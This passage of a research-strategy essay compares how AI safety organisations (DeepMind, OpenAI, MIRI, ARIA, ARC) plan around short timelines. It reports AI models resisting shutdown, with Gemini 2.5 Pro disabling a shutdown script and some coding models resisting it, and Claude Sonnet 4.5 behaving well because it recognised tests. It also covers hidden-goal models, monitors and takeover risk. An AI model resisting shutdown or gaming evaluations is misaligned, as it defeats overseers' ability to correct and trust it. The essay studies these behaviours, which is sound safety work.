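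Africa's factor of two may be too low for mathematical work. A researcher who can get proofs in days can try twenty definitions and discard those with absurd consequences. This shortens a process that used to take months, though it does not reveal which of the remaining definitions matters for real AI systems.

Fast proofs also address part of the objection about trust. A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of whether the AI that wrote it meant to deceive anyone, so even an untrusted model could safely do much of this work. People would still have to read the definitions and the theorem statement closely, because mistakes are easiest to hide in a misleading definition.

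### What to do before the speed-up

On this view, people should work now on the parts of a project that AI will speed up least. Suppose a five-year project needs four years of experiments and one year of human review, and AI makes the experiments ten times as fast but does not speed up the review. The next table compares three ways of preparing before the AI arrives. The last two columns show the chance of finishing in time under two hazard rates after the AI arrives.

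| Preparation | Time still needed | Hazard of 0.5 | Hazard of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 50% | 6% |
| Two years of experiments by hand | 1.2 years | 55% | 9% |
| Better checks that halve the review | 0.9 years | 64% | 17% |

If the checks take no more than two years to build, building them is a better use of the time than running the experiments. The models with hidden goals that could test an interpretability team at a stage gate would also let people score any new detection method automatically. Such tools help human researchers in the meantime, so they are useful even if the speed-up comes late.

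Writing **specifications** takes less effort than any other preparation. For an engineering project, a team can write a detailed plan now and leave the code for later. A useful specification includes the question, why it matters, what would count as an answer, which approaches have failed and what the team is unsure about. A few pages may be enough, and writing them often takes days, while the project itself would take months. For theory, the equivalent is a precise conjecture with small examples that any good definition should handle correctly.

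Some data take the same time to collect however capable AI becomes. A commenter on Nesov's essay gave the example of ageing research, where scientists have to follow slow processes for years and AI can only analyse what they recorded. In AI safety, a study of how a monitor performs over a year of real use takes a year. So does a study of whether staff who rely on AI lose the ability to notice its errors, a loss that Chan and colleagues list as one way automation could weaken oversight. A year-long study needed by 2028 has to begin by 2027.

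**Integration** means fitting AI into the way a team works, and it can take up much of the period when AI speeds up work. Suppose AI makes a team three times as fast for a year and then ten times as fast for another. If the team adapts at once, it does 13 years' worth of work. If it works at its previous speed for the first six months of each year, it does only 8.5. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. Africa reports that Anthropic found a lack of context and tools was still holding its AI systems back, and that its staff responded with shared documents and better tooling.

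Teams also need to know whether the preparation is working. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how much AI speeds up their safety teams compared with their capabilities teams, starting with staff surveys and tests on research tasks. If AI sped up capabilities research three times as much as safety research, a company would have reason to give its safety teams more computing power or earlier access to new models. Without these measurements, it might notice the gap too late to respond.

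Some work should not wait for better AI. A weakness in a model that people already use is worth finding now, and research that could affect a law has to be finished before the vote. Research that other teams need before they can start should not wait either. People also have to do some research themselves to learn how to judge it, and they will need that skill to supervise AI researchers. A team that postponed every project AI might one day do faster would also have little work to hand over.

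## What research organisations have chosen

Several organisations have had to choose between quick and deep work, and some have published their reasons. Few of these quantified the choice, but most explained how much time they expected to have and why they changed course.

### Google DeepMind's preference for early results

In April 2025 Google DeepMind set out its overall plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues. They thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Because time might be short, they wanted an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company could put mitigations in place quickly whenever it needed them. They therefore concentrated on methods that fit the way developers already train and run models, such as better oversight during training and monitoring of models in use. They thought slower research, such as agent foundations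 and formal methods, was also worth funding, but left it out of the main plan.

The company's interpretability team reached a similar position, mainly because it was disappointed by its own research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, and the team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious version of this goal was probably dead. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team now works directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well, using whatever method is simplest.

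They think AGI is likely enough within two to five years that they particularly value work that pays off by then. But they would recommend much the same approach if AGI were 20 years away, because they think research progresses faster when researchers often find out whether they are right.

Much of the evidence behind the change came from sparse autoencoders, which the team spent a large part of 2024 working on. These networks break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much understanding of the model a given score represented.

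The team learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features did help researchers find things they were not looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team therefore reduced its work on sparse autoencoders but did not conclude that they were useless.

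One method's disappointing results are only weak evidence against complete understanding, but Nanda and colleagues also cite other obstacles. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the disabled part look less important than it is. Newer models act over many steps and use outside tools, so there is much more behaviour to explain.

### Proxy tasks and two-week trials

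Each of the team's projects now needs a proxy task, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a particular safety goal. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. If passing the test wouldn't make the researchers more confident that they could do the same with a future model, they need a different task.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A group led by Jack Lindsey identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

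The researchers derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used this case to argue for simple methods. Subtracting the pattern could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, although Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did.

Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning rather than study its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, its reasoning showed researchers that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change, so a quick answer that is correct for one system can tell developers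 little about another.

In exploratory work, the team's researchers aim to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and they drop it if they see no promising signs. If they want to continue without a proxy task, the team recommends only one extension, also of fixed length.

Suppose one direction in ten is good and a full attempt takes six months. Researchers who complete every attempt need five years on average to find a good direction. If they can use a two-week trial to identify half of the good directions and rule out all the bad ones, they need about 15 months, including the rest of the successful attempt. With these numbers, the trial saves time as long as they can use it to identify at least one in 12 of the good directions.

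This calculation treats all good directions as equally valuable, but critics think the best ones are the most likely to fail a short trial. A commenter on the post argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't either. Nanda and colleagues accept that aggressive time limits might sacrifice breakthroughs, and want some of the field to follow its curiosity. But they think too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it.

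One of Lindsey's projects gives the critics some support. Its researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before finding a pattern of activity that led to concrete tests. A two-week limit might have ended the project. Nanda and colleagues attribute the success of Lindsey's group partly to good judgement and early access to new models, advantages that most researchers lack.

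### Gao's case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing for himself rather than his team. He argues that full understanding is worth seeking, even though partial understanding is useful sooner, because outward behaviour may not reveal whether a model is scheming. He also compares behavioural experiments to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would expose several wrong assumptions at once.

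His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to predict when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail eventually, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao also wants regular measurements, but his tests concern the explanation itself:

- **Feature quality.** Researchers explain when a feature becomes active, use the explanation to predict its activity, and put the predicted values into the model. If the explanation is good, the model performs as well as before.
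- **Circuit faithfulness.** A circuit is a set of internal parts that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers replace the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour survives.

Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress, though a sceptic could reasonably see it as a sign that the goal is far away.

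Researchers have made progress in interpreting small models. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trains new models that are easier to interpret, so the comparison with an existing model is less direct. Randomly chosen parts of the new models are also much harder to interpret than the parts in these circuits.

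Gao doesn't expect the method to work on the largest models. He hopes it could lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, from which researchers would learn how to interpret a larger one. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had not yet interpreted, which suggests that much work remains even at this scale.

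A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether the goal is possible. The commenter argued that a capable AI contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the goal is only a more reliable partial explanation, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious.

### What the interpretability dispute depends on

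The two camps agree more than their names suggest. Nanda and colleagues want reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, and they are willing to use complex methods that outperform simple ones on a proxy task. They disagree with Gao about what to measure and where an additional researcher would do the most good.

Both kinds of test can mislead. Explanations can score better every year without helping anyone make a model safe, a concern Google DeepMind's team had about sparse autoencoders. A method can also pass a proxy task for reasons that won't apply later. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it is about to lie would do well on some tests but miss a model that hides its intention.

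The deadline matters more for Gao's programme, although he doesn't give one. Another commenter who favours ambitious work suggested calling an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. A ten-year programme has about a 25% chance of finishing in time at Greenblatt's hazard rate and a 57% chance on Ord's forecast. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years therefore has to rely on AI to speed the programme up.

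The pragmatic case seems stronger if the deadline is near. The Sonnet 4.5 work corrected a company's safety test while the company could still use the result, and Gao gives no comparable example from work on complete explanations. His case is stronger if dangerous systems will differ greatly from current ones, or if training against a partial signal teaches models to hide their thoughts. In its entry on pragmatic interpretability, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers already take the pragmatic approach, so the field can support it without moving everyone to it.

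### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI set the most definite deadline. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), it gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave the target date as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

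The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To make this system trustworthy, the team would develop training methods for tasks that people cannot judge unaided, and automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

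Parts of this plan could be useful even if the whole failed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns and colleagues on the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model and found that it outperformed that model. This was an early test of whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The team lasted about ten months. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, shortly after both leaders left, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Leike publicly complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the research had failed or that the forecast had changed.

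Leike continued similar work at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. The original target date is still about seven months away, and the automated researcher that OpenAI wanted exists only in part.

The episode suggests that a planner should allow for the sponsor ending the work as well as for the deadline. If the two risks are independent, their hazard rates add. At Greenblatt's hazard rate, a four-year programme has a 57% chance of finishing before the deadline. Adding a hazard rate of 0.2 a year for cancellation by the sponsor lowers that chance to 26%. The 0.2 rate is invented, but a funder could estimate the rate for a particular company or agency. The risk of cancellation is a further reason to publish partial results early.

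### MIRI's move from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided that its own kind of research was too slow. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. From 2023, MIRI therefore pursued an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, along with public communication and a smaller amount of research. By May 2024, it had prioritised policy, communication and technical governance research over technical alignment research (MIRI, 2024).

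Bourgon's argument compares how long alignment research would take with how long remains, but it doesn't require a precise deadline. If alignment would take 50 years, it is too slow whether the deadline is five or 20 years away. The release of ChatGPT also mattered because it had made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for an agreement between governments.

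Many readers on the EA Forum welcomed the change. One critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from doing technical research. Another reader asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could affect policy. MIRI did not publish a result that would make it reverse its decision.

*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* reported several new teams and enough money for about two years. A member of MIRI's communications team told Roko on the EA Forum that some alignment research continued, though much less than before. In 2025 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

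Governments have not agreed to the halt that MIRI wants, nearly three years after its strategy update. Policy work can take as long as research to produce results, so switching to it does not by itself solve the problem of a near deadline. But public understanding of the risk, or a detailed treaty proposal, might still be useful if governments adopt something weaker than a halt.

### ARIA's response to faster AI progress

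The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, changed its plans mainly because AI improved faster than the agency expected. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. ARIA planned to award a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning part.

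ARIA called off its search for a grant recipient in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary models anyway. He already expected to reject all the applicants when a colleague suggested stopping at once.

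This is a real case of postponing work that better AI may do more easily. However, ARIA responded to faster progress by moving the £18 million to other deep work: the theory and software that people and AI systems need to write and check mathematical proofs about complex systems. These tools become more useful as AI gets better at proofs, whereas a specially trained model could soon have been out of date.

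ARIA changed the programme again in 2026. A second reason for revising the plan, given in May in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (Ammann, 2026), was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had expected faster feedback. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

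ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains, but let the first round run to its scheduled end. This was fairly easy because ARIA funds the work in phases and had not yet committed the money for the second round. The new plan, which is to secure networks and software, is more likely to produce something usable before the programme ends in late 2027. It is also less ambitious about AI safety, because that security alone would not keep a misaligned system under control.

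### A deep programme that continues

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still pursuing theory that may take years to become useful. It wants to use the structure of a model's network to predict the model's behaviour, including behaviour too rare for ordinary tests to find. Its explanations are meant for algorithms to use, and people may not be able to understand them. The review's entry on this kind of work, *Heuristic explanations*, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers are doing it.

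ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowing a model's structure could reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. A tester who runs the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. A tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

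Until 2025 ARC had no clear standard for judging its methods. It then adopted the "matching sampling principle", which compares them with random sampling. Averaging a model's output over n random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by n. ARC conjectures that for every network design, some method does at least as well on average in a similar amount of time. The method may use a short explanation of the network's structure but may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

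ARC reported its fastest progress in years after adopting this goal. Its best result so far is an algorithm for networks with random weights. The algorithm uses statistics such as averages and correlations at one layer to estimate those at the next, and is more efficient than random testing. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on it.

Random networks have learned nothing, though, and the safety problem concerns trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it in an estimate. It says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real-world data or on defining the behaviour it wants to reward.

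### Why start theory so late?

Paul Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, although by November he thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. People might then gain months or years by slowing AI development, but he expects that period to be chaotic, with human attention scarce and AI possibly still poor at conceptual research. He therefore wants a different approach ready beforehand.

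Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If ARC's success is independent of whether existing methods fail, its solution would be both needed and available in 2 to 3% of cases. He expects a much smaller reduction in total risk, for example from 20% to 19.6%, allowing for the chance that other groups find a solution or that ARC's goes unused. He still considers this better than almost anything else an organisation of ARC's size could do.

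In a reply to a reader, he also gives one of the main arguments against his choice, which is that existing methods may be good enough in principle and a takeover may happen because developers apply them badly. In that case, more work on those methods would help more than a new theory.

ARC will also have an early point at which to decide whether to continue, because Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that it will discover within 6 to 12 months that its approach doesn't work. If half of all failures would become apparent within a year, finding no fatal problem by then would raise ARC's chance of success from 10% to about 18%. ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible, so its plan doesn't depend on human labour alone.

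### Comparing the decisions

| Programme | Stated deadline | Usable partial results | Criterion for stopping | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind interpretability | AGI may come in 2–5 years | Tools for testing current models | No promising signs after two weeks, with one extension | Disappointing research and better models to study |
| Gao's ambitious interpretability | None | Explanations of behaviours in small models | None stated | No change |
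| OpenAI Superalignment | Mid-2027 | Published experiments | None stated before the target date | Leaders left after a dispute over priorities |
| MIRI | No date, but too soon for alignment research | Public information and policy research | None stated | Slow research and a political opportunity |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | Programme ends in late 2027 | Open-source tools | Review between funding phases | Faster AI progress |
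| ARC | Before AI is broadly superhuman | Algorithms for simple networks | Evidence that the approach fails, perhaps within a year | Need for a concrete goal |

Of these organisations, only ARIA changed course mainly because of news about AI progress. Google DeepMind's team and ARC both adopted stricter tests in response to problems in their own research, although the DeepMind team moved towards quick applications and ARC stayed with theory. Researchers can therefore combine deep work with regular feedback, at least when they can find a small problem that the theory should already solve.

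These are the organisations' own explanations, and they may be incomplete. A team that has lost interest in a project, or lost the people who could do it, can sincerely give shorter timelines as the reason for stopping. The sample is also biased towards organisations that explained their choices. One commenter thanked Nanda for writing about his team's change because "most people pivot quietly".

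None of the cases has a control group, so nobody knows what Google DeepMind would have found with another two years of reverse-engineering, or whether MIRI's researchers would have made a breakthrough. Even the final results would be weak evidence about deep work in general. Three programmes would all fail 73% of the time if each had a 10% chance of success, and 34% of the time if each had a 30% chance. Three failures would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about two to one.

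The cases mainly show what can go wrong. A team can spend much of a year improving a number without knowing what it means, and a company can end a four-year programme in its first year. They also show that a funder can cancel a large grant within days of deciding it is no longer worthwhile.

Interpretability could allow a fairer comparison, because both camps can work on the same models. An outside group could give a pragmatic team and an ambitious team the same hidden-goal tests, with equal time, staff and access. Repeating the tests with each new generation of models could show whether the simple methods begin to fail as models change, as Gao expects, and whether the more complete explanations are ready by then.
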